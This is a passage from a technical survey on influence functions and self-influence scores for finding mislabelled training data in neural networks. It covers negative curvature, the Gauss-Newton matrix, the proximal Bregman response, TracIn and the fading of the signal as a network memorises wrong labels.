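A little damping makes the problem worse, because it moves the negative curvature closer to zero. When damping is exactly 0.1, the clean example's score is undefined, and just above 0.1 it is very large and positive. With damping of 0.15, the matrix is positive definite, as the derivation requires, but the clean example still ranks first because the formula divides by 0.05. The ranking becomes correct only when damping exceeds about 0.24.

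With heavy damping, $H$ hardly matters next to $\lambda I$, so

$$\lambda\, g_z^\top (H + \lambda I)^{-1} g_z \;\to\; \lVert g_z \rVert^2 \quad\text{as } \lambda \to \infty.$$

At a damping of 100, multiplying the scores by 100 gives 3.92 and 0.29, almost exactly the squared gradient lengths. A good result with heavy damping therefore supports ranking by gradient length, but it is weak evidence about whether the curvature correction helps.

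### Where the formula sends the parameters

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examine five assumptions behind influence functions and prove that the formula does not require the first, convexity. Suppose the gradient of the training loss is zero at the trained parameters and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero. If we slightly change the weight of one example, the gradient is zero at a new point nearby, and $-H^{-1}g_z$ is the rate at which that point moves as the weight changes.

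However, training may not go to the new point. Along the second parameter of the example, the training loss behaves like $-0.05\,t^2$, where $t$ is the distance from the trained value. Removing the clean example subtracts about $0.5\,t/n$ from this loss, so the slope is now zero at $t = -5/n$, which is a maximum along this parameter. At $t = 0$ the loss now decreases towards positive $t$, so gradient descent moves away from the point given by the formula. The formula gives an estimated fall of about $2.5/n$ in the example's own loss, but the first steps of training without the example would raise it.

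Real networks can have much stronger negative curvature. Schioppa and colleagues found a Hessian eigenvalue of about $-5$ in a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, while the penalty on large weights was on the order of $10^{-4}$. Damping would have to exceed about 5 to make that Hessian positive definite. They also cite evidence that most eigenvalues of a network's Hessian lie near zero. With damping of 6, these flat directions would all have a curvature of about 6, and the score would weight them almost equally. The direction with eigenvalue $-5$ would have a curvature of about 1, so it would count about six times as much as a flat one.

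Negative curvature also causes errors in iterative solvers. When the curvature is $-0.1$, the true inverse multiplies the gradient by $-10$. Ten iterations of basic LiSSA multiply it by $1 + 1.1 + \dots + 1.1^{10}$, or about 18.5, which has the wrong sign, and further iterations make the number grow without limit. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) handles this instability with damping and a small enough step size. Conjugate gradient, another standard solver, also assumes a positive definite matrix. When Schioppa and colleagues used it, the correlation between their influence scores and the measured changes in loss was close to zero. They got useful scores after switching to the conjugate residual method, which tolerates negative eigenvalues. The solver may therefore have caused some of the reported failures of influence functions.

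Another remedy is to ignore the flat directions, as Arnoldi iteration does. If it keeps just the first direction in the two-parameter example, the scores are 2 and 0.02. Schioppa and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which this method found mislabelled examples better than the full Hessian did. But Arnoldi iteration would miss the mislabelled email with a unique word, whose high leverage comes from a direction with little curvature.

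### The Gauss-Newton matrix

Most recent work avoids negative curvature by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. For a two-class network, let $f$ be the log-odds of the recorded label, $p$ its probability and $\phi$ the gradient of $f$. Differentiating the loss $\log(1 + e^{-f})$ twice gives

$$\nabla^2 L = p(1-p)\,\phi\phi^\top \;-\; (1-p)\,\nabla^2 f.$$

The first term comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the output. It can't be negative in any direction $v$, since $v^\top\phi\phi^\top v = (\phi^\top v)^2$. The second term comes from the curvature of the network's output as a function of the parameters, and it can have either sign. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ averages the first term over the training set and drops the second. For a network with several outputs, $G$ also has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs, as are squared error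 and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With damping $\lambda$, every eigenvalue of $G + \lambda I$ is at least $\lambda$, so self-influence is positive for any example with a non-zero gradient. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), this substitute for the Hessian tends to work well in practice.

The model that predicts one number for the labels 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13 becomes non-convex if we write its prediction as a product of two parameters, $ab$. Suppose training stops early, at $a = b = 1$. The two matrices are then

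$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -3 \\ -3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every example's gradient points along $(1, 1)$ or directly against it. The curvature in that direction is $-2$ according to $H$ and $2$ according to $G$:

| Label | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-influence with $H$ | −1 | −4 | −4 | −9 | −144 |
| Self-influence with $G$ and negligible damping | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 144 |

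The outlier ranks last when self-influence is computed with the Hessian and first when it is computed with the Gauss-Newton matrix. If training continues until $ab = 5$, the residuals average to zero, so the term that the Gauss-Newton matrix drops from the Hessian vanishes and the two matrices are equal.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) calls the dropped part the residual term. Its weight in the two-class formula is $1-p$, which is small for examples the network fits well and largest for those it fits badly. Early in training, mislabelled examples are likely to contribute more than their share to the error in $G$.

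The Gauss-Newton matrix can still give a clean example a very high score. Suppose the clean example with gradient $(0.2, 0.5)$ is the only one of 1,000 training examples whose gradient has a component along the second parameter, and the model gives its label a probability of 0.8. The Gauss-Newton curvature in that direction is then 0.001. If the first curvature is still 2 and the damping is 0.05, the clean example scores 4.92 and the mislabelled one 1.95. The divisor for the second direction is small because no other training example constrains that direction, so the clean example really is an outlier. With the Hessian, the clean example also scored higher, but the small divisor of 0.05 came from adding 0.15 to $-0.1$ and was not evidence about the other examples.

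### Comparing influence estimates with retraining

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) presented the best-known evidence against influence functions in networks. They started with Iris, a data set of four measurements on each of 150 flowers from three species, because a network for it is small enough that its Hessian can be inverted exactly. They took the test flower with the highest loss, estimated each training flower's influence on it, and compared the ranking of these estimates with the ranking of the actual changes in its loss after retraining.

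For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.508 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so damping of 0.001 was added. In another test, widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

This second result is weaker evidence about non-convexity than it seems, because first-order estimates also get worse in a convex model when the number of parameters approaches the number of examples. With one hidden layer, widening the network from 8 to 50 units raises the number of parameters from 67 to 403, from less than the number of examples to more than twice that number.

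The results were mixed for larger networks. On MNIST, again for the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a small convolutional network and 0.22 for ResNet-50, both with weight decay. On CIFAR-10, however, weight decay made the estimates worse for some networks. For example, ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

On ImageNet, correlations were below 0.15, but retraining was a poor standard of comparison there. When Basu and colleagues continued training on all 1.2 million images, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one image.

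An earlier experiment by Koh and Liang gave a more favourable result. They trained a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 steps. The network had not converged and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they used damping of 0.01. For the 100 training images with the most estimated influence on a test image, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86. The two papers' results are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. Basu and colleagues got a correlation of 0.95 by the same measure for a network of about this size with weight decay, and 0.41 without it. Koh and Liang's network was also small for its data, with about two images per parameter.

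Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found that neither width nor depth had a significant effect on the correlation. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian did grow with both, as Basu and colleagues had found, so steeper curvature alone did not seem to harm the estimates. Epifano and colleagues suspect the validation procedure instead. Rank correlation can be high even when the predicted changes don't match the real ones. Two of their networks scored about 0.85, but the predictions matched in only one. They also object to retraining from the already trained parameters, because on MNIST the test loss fluctuated during this retraining, which suggests that the network was leaving its original minimum.

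Epifano and colleagues' Iris result provides little evidence about negative curvature, because they retrained only the last layer and computed gradients only for that layer. The loss is convex in that layer's parameters when the earlier layers are fixed. In the depth experiment, the last layer has 18 parameters at every network depth. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they too found that the correlation fell sharply in larger networks, and they say they could not determine exactly where the procedure fails.

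All these tests measure influence on a test point. The objection to rank correlation matters less for self-influence, because someone checking labels uses only the order of the scores.

### A different question from retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. They measured each part by how far it moved the network's outputs on the training data, averaged over 20 random removals. The numbers below are for ResNet-20 on a tenth of MNIST.

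1. **Warm start (4.43).** Retraining from random parameters can end at a different minimum from retraining that starts at the trained parameters. The influence formula describes only the neighbourhood of the trained parameters.
2. **Proximity (4.06).** Damping penalises any move away from the trained parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
3. **Non-convergence (4.94).** If training stopped early, retraining also continues the unfinished training.
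4. **Linearisation (0.001).** The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
5. **Solver (0.002).** LiSSA only approximates the inverse.

In the one-number model, non-convergence can mislead. Suppose training stops at $\theta = 4$ instead of 5. The example with label 4 has no residual, so its self-influence is zero. Retraining without this example moves $\theta$ to 5.25 and raises its loss from 0 to 0.78. But most of that rise is not due to the removal, because training for longer on all five examples would have moved $\theta$ to 5 anyway.

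Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions answer a different question from retraining. They call the quantity that answers it the proximal Bregman response. If $\theta^s$ denotes the parameters where training stopped, the response to removing $z$ is the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i),\, f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2.$$

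The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the loss at the new output lies above the tangent at the old output. For squared error it is half the squared difference between the two outputs. The first term therefore keeps the network's predictions close to what they were, the second pushes up the loss on $z$, and the third keeps the parameters close to $\theta^s$. If we linearise the network's outputs and approximate the loss by a quadratic, the solution becomes the influence formula with $G + \lambda I$.

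When this target is used for self-influence, the loss on $z$ never falls, even in a non-convex network. The first and third terms are zero at $\theta^s$ and can't be negative anywhere, so the expression starts at $-L(z, \theta^s)/n$. Minimising it can't raise that value, and only the second term can fall below its starting value, so the loss on $z$ must rise or stay the same. Leave-one-out retraining guarantees this only if training finds the global minimum both with and without $z$.

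Influence estimates matched the new target much better than they matched retraining. In a network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST, the correlation between estimated and measured changes in test loss was 0.98 for the proximal Bregman response, 0.22 for retraining from the trained parameters and $-0.55$ for retraining from the original starting point. For ResNet-20, the three correlations were 0.81, 0.02 and 0.09. Bae and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the true Hessian in place of the Gauss-Newton matrix. On all four data sets, this lowered the estimates' rank correlation with the new target, for example from 0.91 to 0.81 on MNIST, but it was still far higher than their correlation with retraining.

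Bae and colleagues also tested self-influence. They took a tenth of MNIST, gave random labels to 10 per cent of its images, and trained a network with two hidden layers. They then ranked the images by an estimate of how much removing each one would raise the loss on that image. The top 20 per cent of the ranking by the proximal Bregman response contained more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images, and influence estimates performed similarly. A network's influence estimates can therefore help find wrong labels even when they fail to predict the results of retraining. But they compared these rankings only with random order, so the test does not show that using curvature works better than ranking by training loss or gradient length alone.

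Their account is now a standard justification for the damped Gauss-Newton matrix. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) relies on it, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents the proximal Bregman response as a way to avoid the poor practical performance of the original formula. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) arrives at damping differently, by replacing the inverse Hessian with a covariance over random parameters near the trained ones. Damped influence is the leading term of the result, and the damping sets how tightly the random parameters cluster. For a single example, this covariance becomes the variance of the example's own loss, and a variance can't be negative.

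### How long an estimate stays accurate

Schioppa and colleagues think that most of the five assumptions they examine can be repaired. Their proof shows that convexity is unnecessary, and Arnoldi iteration can handle a Hessian with zero eigenvalues. The third and fourth assumptions concern the path of training, which Hessian-based scores ignore. TracIn follows the path but adds up the effects of separate steps as if each step left the later ones unchanged.

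A small shift in the parameters changes every later gradient. Along a direction with curvature $h$, each later step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the shift by $1 - \eta h$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, the factor is 0.8, and 11 per cent of the shift is left after ten steps. With a curvature of $-0.1$, the factor is 1.01, and the shift would grow about 21,000-fold if the curvature stayed the same for 1,000 steps. TracIn gives the original shift the same weight in both cases.

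The fifth assumption is that a small change in an example's weight leads to a small change in the final parameters. Schioppa and colleagues regard this as a real limitation. They prove an upper bound on the distance between two training runs, and this bound grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. They also observed exponential growth in practice, even when both runs used the same batches in the same order.

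They then tested how long influence scores remain accurate. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they slightly reduced the weight of one training example, continued training, and compared the changes in loss on 16 test examples with the predicted changes. They did this for 32 training examples at a time. For BERT, a language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the correlation was high after a few steps and then fell quickly to around zero. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, it peaked at only about 0.3 with TracIn and declined more slowly. They concluded that influence functions can predict the effect of a short period of further training, but not of retraining from scratch.

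The bound is on the parameters, so it applies to an example's own loss as well as to test losses. The measured decay may not apply as directly to an example's own loss. An example's gradient always has a positive inner product with itself, but its inner product with a random test example's gradient may be close to zero, so the effect on its own loss could remain distinguishable from noise for longer. Schioppa and colleagues did not test this.

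### Why self-influence can tolerate poor curvature estimates

With a positive definite matrix such as $G + \lambda I$, the length of the gradient limits the self-influence score on both sides:

$$\frac{\lVert g_z\rVert^2}{\mu_{\max}} \;\le\; g_z^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1} g_z \;\le\; \frac{\lVert g_z\rVert^2}{\mu_{\min}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ and $\mu_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $G + \lambda I$. Their ratio is the condition number. If one example's squared gradient is larger than another's by more than this ratio, it ranks higher whatever the directions of the two gradients. The same bound holds for a damped Hessian that is positive definite. In the two-parameter example, damping of 1 gives a condition number of 3.3. The squared gradients differ by a factor of 13.8, so the mislabelled example must come first. With damping of 0.15 the condition number is 43, and the bound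 guarantees nothing.

Influence on a test point lacks this protection because it is an inner product between two different gradients. Changing the matrix can reverse its sign, however long the gradients are. The low correlations that Basu and colleagues found for test points are therefore a reason to check self-influence in networks, but they do not show that it fails.

The bound is of little use when the condition number is very large. Li and colleagues measured a condition number of $2.71 \times 10^5$ for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so two gradients of the same length could have scores that differ by a factor of 271,000. The matrix they measured is the $Q$ of their leverage form, not a Hessian. It covers only the last layer, whose loss is convex, so extremely flat directions can appear without any negative curvature.

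Even so, in their search for corrupted labels, a randomly chosen corrupted image outranked a randomly chosen clean one 97 per cent of the time. One reason may be that $Q$ comes from the same vectors $\phi(z)$ that the score uses. If $\lambda$ is the damping and $m_k$ is the average squared component of these vectors along the $k$th eigenvector of $Q$, that direction adds on average

$$\frac{m_k}{m_k + \lambda} < 1$$

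to a training example's score. A flat direction can add a lot to the scores of a few examples, but only if most of the others have almost no component along it. The Hessian gives no such limit, because positive and negative curvatures from different examples can cancel and leave a direction nearly flat even when many gradients have large components along it.

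## Memorised labels: why the signal fades as a network fits its errors

A self-influence score is computed from the example's own gradient, whichever curvature matrix it uses. A large network can fit a wrong label so closely that this gradient almost vanishes, and the score shrinks with it.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how easily networks memorise wrong labels. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard image networks. An Inception network with 1.6 million parameters still reached 100 per cent training accuracy, while its test accuracy was 9.78 per cent, about chance for ten classes. On ImageNet, a network matched 95.2 per cent of a million random labels. When they randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, whatever the noise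 level. Weight decay did not reliably prevent memorisation. Inception fitted the random labels even with it, though AlexNet, another network, failed to converge. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the result as a puzzle, because the same networks predict new images well when trained on correct labels.

### One wrong label over a training run

Networks fit correct labels faster than wrong ones. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later it predicted their wrong labels.

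The table compares the photograph of a cat labelled "car" with two correctly labelled photographs of cats, one clear and one blurry. The probabilities for each recorded label are invented but plausible, and the squared residual in brackets stands in for the squared gradient.

| Stage of training | Cat labelled "car" | Clear cat | Blurry cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 (0.81) | 0.1 (0.81) | 0.1 (0.81) |
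| Network has learned the classes | 0.01 (0.98) | 0.9 (0.01) | 0.5 (0.25) |
| Network is memorising | 0.5 (0.25) | 0.99 (0.0001) | 0.8 (0.04) |
| End | 0.999 (0.000001) | 0.999 (0.000001) | 0.98 (0.0004) |
| Sum of squared residuals | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.10 |

At the start, the three images have about the same residual. Once the network recognises cats, the mislabelled image stands out because the network confidently predicts a different label. By the end, the blurry cat has the largest residual. The sum over the four stages still ranks the mislabelled image first, although the final model alone would not.

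Liu and colleagues proved that this pattern also occurs in a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on two noisy clusters, when there are almost as many input dimensions as examples. Most labels are correct, so the first steps move the classifier towards the correct boundary. As it learns, the residuals shrink for correctly labelled examples and grow for mislabelled ones, until the mislabelled examples dominate the gradient. The classifier then fits every wrong label using directions at right angles to the one that separates the clusters. Because the loss is convex, the pattern doesn't depend on depth or non-convexity.

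### Why the score tends to zero

For two classes, the size of the effect follows from the gradient and the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. As before, $p$ is the probability of the recorded label and $\phi$ is the gradient of its log-odds. The loss gradient is therefore $g_z = -(1-p)\,\phi$, and the example adds $\frac{1}{n}p(1-p)\,\phi\phi^\top$ to $G$.

Suppose the example is alone in its feature direction, meaning that no other training example's $\phi$ has a component along this one. All the curvature in that direction then comes from the example itself:

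$$\phi^\top G^{-1}\phi = \frac{n}{p(1-p)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\,g_z^\top G^{-1} g_z = \frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The length of $\phi$ cancels. If other examples share the direction of $\phi$, they add curvature and lower the score. In general the score is $h(1-p)/p$, where $h$ is the example's leverage. Leverage cannot exceed 1, so $(1-p)/p$ is an upper bound for any example. Once a network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.999, the score is at most about 0.001, and damping lowers it further.

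To compare this with the true effect of removal, suppose a model trained on the rest of the data would give the label a probability of 0.01. Training on the example as well raises this probability to $p$ through one private weight, which starts at zero and which no other example affects. Without the example, the weight would stay at zero.

| $p$ when training stops | Score, $(1-p)/p$ | Score with damping | Squared gradient | True rise in own loss |
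|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 4.3 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.053 | 0.01 | 4.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 4.6 |

The scores in the damped column are calculated with $0.1/n$ added to the curvature, and $\phi$ has length 1. As the model fits the label more closely, the true effect of removing the example grows, but every version of the score falls towards zero.

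At $p = 0.999$ the private weight is about 11.5. Removing the example returns this weight to zero, and the slope of the loss rises from 0.001 to 0.99 as it does. The formula predicts that the weight falls by only 1, and multiplies that shift by the slope at the fitted point, 0.001. Correcting the curvature alone would help little, because the true shift of 11.5 times 0.001 is still only 0.0115. An accurate estimate would require recomputing the loss at the new parameters.

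A memorised error with a low score still ranks first if every other score is lower. But suppose the blurry cat has a leverage of 0.1 and its label has a probability of 0.98. Its score is $0.1 \times 0.02/0.98$, or about 0.002, twice that of the memorised error, so the cat ranks above it.

### Features that the network builds for itself

The derivation assumes that the wrong example has a direction that no other example shares. In a model with fixed features, that direction must already exist, as it did for the email with a unique word. A clear photograph of a cat has no such direction, since its features resemble those of thousands of other cat photographs.

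Suppose a linear model must give log-odds of $+3$ to one image and $-3$ to another. If their features are 0.1 apart, the weight vector needs a length of at least $6/0.1 = 60$, and weights that large would disturb the predictions for many other images. A deep network can instead change its earlier layers until the two images' features are 2 apart, and then final-layer weights of length 3 are enough. The wrong label now applies in a small region of input space around one photograph, where the other cats barely constrain the prediction.

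Feldman and Zhang found very little memorisation when they retrained only the last layer, which supports this account. A last-layer score therefore leaves out a large part of an example's influence.

More direct evidence is mixed. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, measured how quickly a network's features change around different training images by comparing the inner products of the output gradients within groups of 100 images from one epoch to the next. The features changed faster around images that the network fitted badly. When 10 per cent of the labels were random, however, the rate of change fell sharply for the images the network fitted worst. Paul and colleagues suggest that those images may be too hard to learn. If the network does eventually fit them, much of the change around them may happen later.

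### TracIn on CIFAR-10

The best-known test of self-influence in a network that has memorised its errors comes from Pruthi and colleagues. They first trained a ResNet-56 on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, reaching 93.4 per cent test accuracy. They then changed the labels of 10 per cent of the 50,000 training images, giving each image the wrong class to which this network assigned the highest probability. Training on the corrupted set lowered test accuracy to 87.0 per cent, but training accuracy was 99.6 per cent. The network therefore failed to fit at most 200 images, so it had learned at least 4,800 of the 5,000 wrong labels.

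They ranked the images by three scores, all computed from the last layer:

- TracIn self-influence, summed over nine checkpoints, one every 30 epochs from epoch 30 to epoch 270.
- Influence-function self-influence at the end of training, with the last layer's inverse Hessian computed directly.
- The representer point method, which writes the last layer's output as a weighted sum over training examples. An example's weight is proportional to its residual after further training of that layer.

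The top 20 per cent of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels. The top 20 per cent of each of the other two rankings contained less than 50 per cent, though this may still be well above the 20 per cent expected from random order. Correcting the labels found with TracIn also improved test accuracy more than correcting those found with the other two rankings.

TracIn weights each checkpoint by the learning rate, which was 0.1 until epoch 90 and then fell tenfold three times. The first three checkpoints therefore have about 90 per cent of the total weight, and the final one has 0.03 per cent. Weighting the checkpoints equally gave similar results, as one would expect if the late gradients are tiny.

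Among the top 10 per cent of images, the checkpoint at epoch 30 found more mislabelled deer and frogs, and the one at epoch 150 found more mislabelled trucks. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the difference to the network learning the classes at different times. A mislabelled frog stands out only after the network can recognise frogs and before it has memorised that frog's label, so no single checkpoint is best for every class.

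### Was the comparison fair to influence functions?

The experiment changed two things at once, because TracIn leaves out curvature and also uses nine checkpoints, whereas the influence function used only the final model. By then, the network had fitted at least 96 per cent of the wrong labels. The representer method also starts from the final model, and it did about as badly as the influence function even though it does not use the inverse Hessian. This suggests that timing explains much of the gap between TracIn and the influence function. A fairer test would compute $g_z^\top H^{-1} g_z$ at the same nine checkpoints, and compare both versions with TracIn at epoch 270 alone.

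An unstable inverse Hessian could explain the gap. In a ten-class model, adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the exact Hessian has zero eigenvalues unless it includes a penalty on the weights. Pruthi and colleagues do not explain how they handled this. Confident predictions also flatten the loss in the remaining directions. Non-convexity is a poor explanation, since all three scores use only the last layer, where the loss is convex. An iterative solver did not introduce errors either.

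The choice of wrong labels may have further disadvantaged leave-one-out methods. Changing each label to the most likely wrong class produces similar mistakes, such as many cats labelled "dog", and similar mistakes can mask one another.

Pruthi and colleagues' second experiment complicates this explanation. They trained a smaller network, with 240,000 parameters, on MNIST with 10 per cent wrong labels, and used gradients for all of its layers. The network matched only 89.94 per cent of its training labels, roughly what one would expect if it had learned the digits and ignored the errors. Its test accuracy was only 89.95 per cent, though, so it probably misclassified some correctly labelled digits as well. TracIn still found more errors than the other methods, and fading cannot explain that result if the network had not memorised the wrong labels. The influence function had a different problem,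 because Pruthi and colleagues estimated the inverse Hessian with a randomised method that sometimes failed to converge, and they report considerable noise in the scores.

The gap is much smaller in a later comparison. *f-INE* (2025) repeated the search on MNIST, with a small network and 20 per cent of the labels changed at random. On average, its method found 3.83 per cent more wrong labels than influence functions, and only 0.05 per cent more than TracIn. Random errors are easier to find than likely ones, so the two results are compatible, but the large gap on CIFAR-10 does not show how the methods compare in general.

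Gradient-based scores underrate confidently fitted examples because a low loss tends to come with a small gradient. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call this the low-loss penalty in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They proved that, with a single output and a standard loss such as binary cross-entropy, a lower loss always means a smaller derivative of the loss with respect to the output.

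They demonstrated this by adding 150 handwritten zeros, labelled "airplane", to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. A network trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while one trained with them always predicted "airplane", so the 150 images clearly determined the prediction. Yet none of the standard estimators consistently ranked them among the five most influential images for a new zero. Estimators that used the whole training run did up to ten times better than those that used only the final model.

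To fix this, they scale every gradient to length 1, which improved their measure of ranking quality by up to 25 times. This works for influence on a test example but not for TracIn self-influence, because the inner product of a unit vector with itself is always 1, so every example gets the same score. Placing an inverse Gauss-Newton matrix between the two unit vectors gives an example that shares its direction with no other a score of $n/\left(p(1-p)\lVert\phi\rVert^2\right)$, which grows as the network memorises the label. But correctly labelled examples with rare features would also score high once the network fits them confidently.

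### Gradient lengths early in training

If the signal fades late in training, it can be measured early instead. Paul and colleagues proposed two scores for this, although they wanted to find examples worth keeping rather than wrong labels. The GraNd score is the length of an example's loss gradient at a given point in training, averaged over random starting parameters. The EL2N score is the length of the error vector (the predicted probabilities minus the recorded label), averaged in the same way.

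Both are closely related to TracIn. In the last layer, the squared length of the gradient is the squared length of the error vector times the squared length of the image's features. At one checkpoint of one run, TracIn's last-layer self-influence is therefore the squared EL2N score times the squared length of the features.

Paul and colleagues used scores from only a few epochs into training to discard half of CIFAR-10 without losing test accuracy. They averaged each score over ten training runs because scores from a single network worked less well. Someone cleaning data would have to do those extra runs too, although each can be short.

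The highest-scoring examples were not the most useful ones. Paul and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 by EL2N at epoch 10 and trained networks on a window of 40 per cent of the images, which they moved up the ranking. Accuracy improved until the window reached the top, and the best window left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images. When 10 per cent of the labels were random, the best window left out more of these images. This fits the idea that wrong labels collect at the top early in training, but the evidence is indirect, because Paul and colleagues measured the accuracy of the retrained networks and not how many of the top-ranked images had wrong labels.

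Paul and colleagues also compared their scores with memorisation scores for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and found no correlation. This may be because an image from a difficult class has a large gradient early on, even if the network eventually learns its label from the other images in the class. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) uses a different early-warning signal, the training step after which the network always classifies an example correctly. That step correlated moderately with the memorisation score.

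The original version of Paul and colleagues' paper also reported that GraNd worked at initialisation, before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, could not reproduce this. Scores at initialisation were no better than random for choosing which images to discard, and they correlated strongly with the length of the input, essentially the brightness of the pixels. A linear classifier with $C$ classes shows why. Its gradient length is the length of the error vector times the length of the input. Before training, each class has a probability of about $1/C$, so the error vector has a length of about $\sqrt{(C-1)/C}$, or 0.95 for ten classes, for every image, whatever its label.

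Kirsch traced the original result to a bug in a software library. The code treated step 0 as if no step had been given, so a request for that checkpoint loaded the latest one instead, and the supposedly untrained networks had been trained. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper. The scores from later epochs did reproduce, so early measurement can work, but only after the network has learned something about the classes.

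### Choosing when to measure

Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. They advise against checkpoints from the very beginning of training, when the loss fluctuates, and expect checkpoints after convergence to be of little use. On MNIST, scores from a single mid-training checkpoint agreed better with a sum over all training steps than scores from the last checkpoint did.

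A few epochs can change how well a score separates wrong labels from correct ones, but the effect varies by score. *LiLAW* (2025) tested several measures of example difficulty on CIFAR-100 with half of the labels wrong. For Data-IQ, the chance that a random wrong label outranked a random correct one fell from 0.94 at epoch 3 to 0.83 at epoch 10. For AUM, which accumulates information over the run, it only fell from 0.968 to 0.964. DataMaps was no better than chance at epoch 3 and reached 0.70 by epoch 10. None of these is a self-influence score, and ten epochs may be too few for full memorisation, but the results suggest that accumulating over the run makes the choice of epoch matter less.

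A single snapshot can give misleading scores, even from a well-chosen epoch. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiment, the median loss on the handwritten zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude within the third epoch. Hoogland (2025) found in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that the influence of one example on another can peak sharply or change sign as a network moves from one stage of learning to the next. TracIn self-influence cannot change sign, but it can have peaks that widely spaced checkpoints miss.

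Recent studies of data cleaning therefore often use the whole training run. In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) chose TracIn partly because influential examples can appear uninfluential by the end of training, an effect they call "influence fading". Schioppa and colleagues use "fading" for a separate problem, in which influence predictions become less accurate as two training runs diverge.

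In *DiffInf*, Pal, Wang and Chellappa (2026) take the opposite view, that wrong labels often keep large gradients even near convergence. They trained a ResNet-18 to sort face photographs into three age groups, with 30 per cent of the labels wrong, and found that the mislabelled photographs had clearly higher self-influence. But they summed the scores over checkpoints from the whole run, so large early gradients alone could produce the same separation. They also report that the top 5 per cent of the ranking contained about a quarter of the wrong labels, and the top 20 per cent nearly all of them. These figures need caution, because if 30 per cent of the labels are wrong, those groups can contain at most a sixth and two thirds of them respectively. The reported figures would fit a perfect ranking of a data set with 20 per cent wrong labels.

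The loss itself is simpler to accumulate. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes cumulative sample loss, an example's loss averaged over all epochs, as a low-compute proxy for the memorisation score. In the private-weight example, the loss at $p = 0.999$ is 0.001, so the final loss fades as self-influence does, but the average still includes the high early losses.

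*Loss Knows Best* (Alwis, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) avoids memorisation by scoring only examples that the model did not train on. Alwis and colleagues trained a network on one set of surgical videos, saved it after every epoch, and averaged its loss on each frame of other videos over the saved copies. When they inserted wrong labels into those other videos, a randomly chosen mislabelled frame scored higher than a randomly chosen correct one 92 per cent of the time, and the average did much better than the loss at the final checkpoint. To check a whole data set this way, one can split it into parts and score each part with models trained on the others. The private weight then never forms, and the loss on a wrong label stays near its leave-one-out value, 4.6 in the example above. Rare but correct frames can also have a high loss, so Alwis and colleagues treat the score as a way to choose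 frames for review, not as proof of an error.

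## Whether the ranking survives retraining

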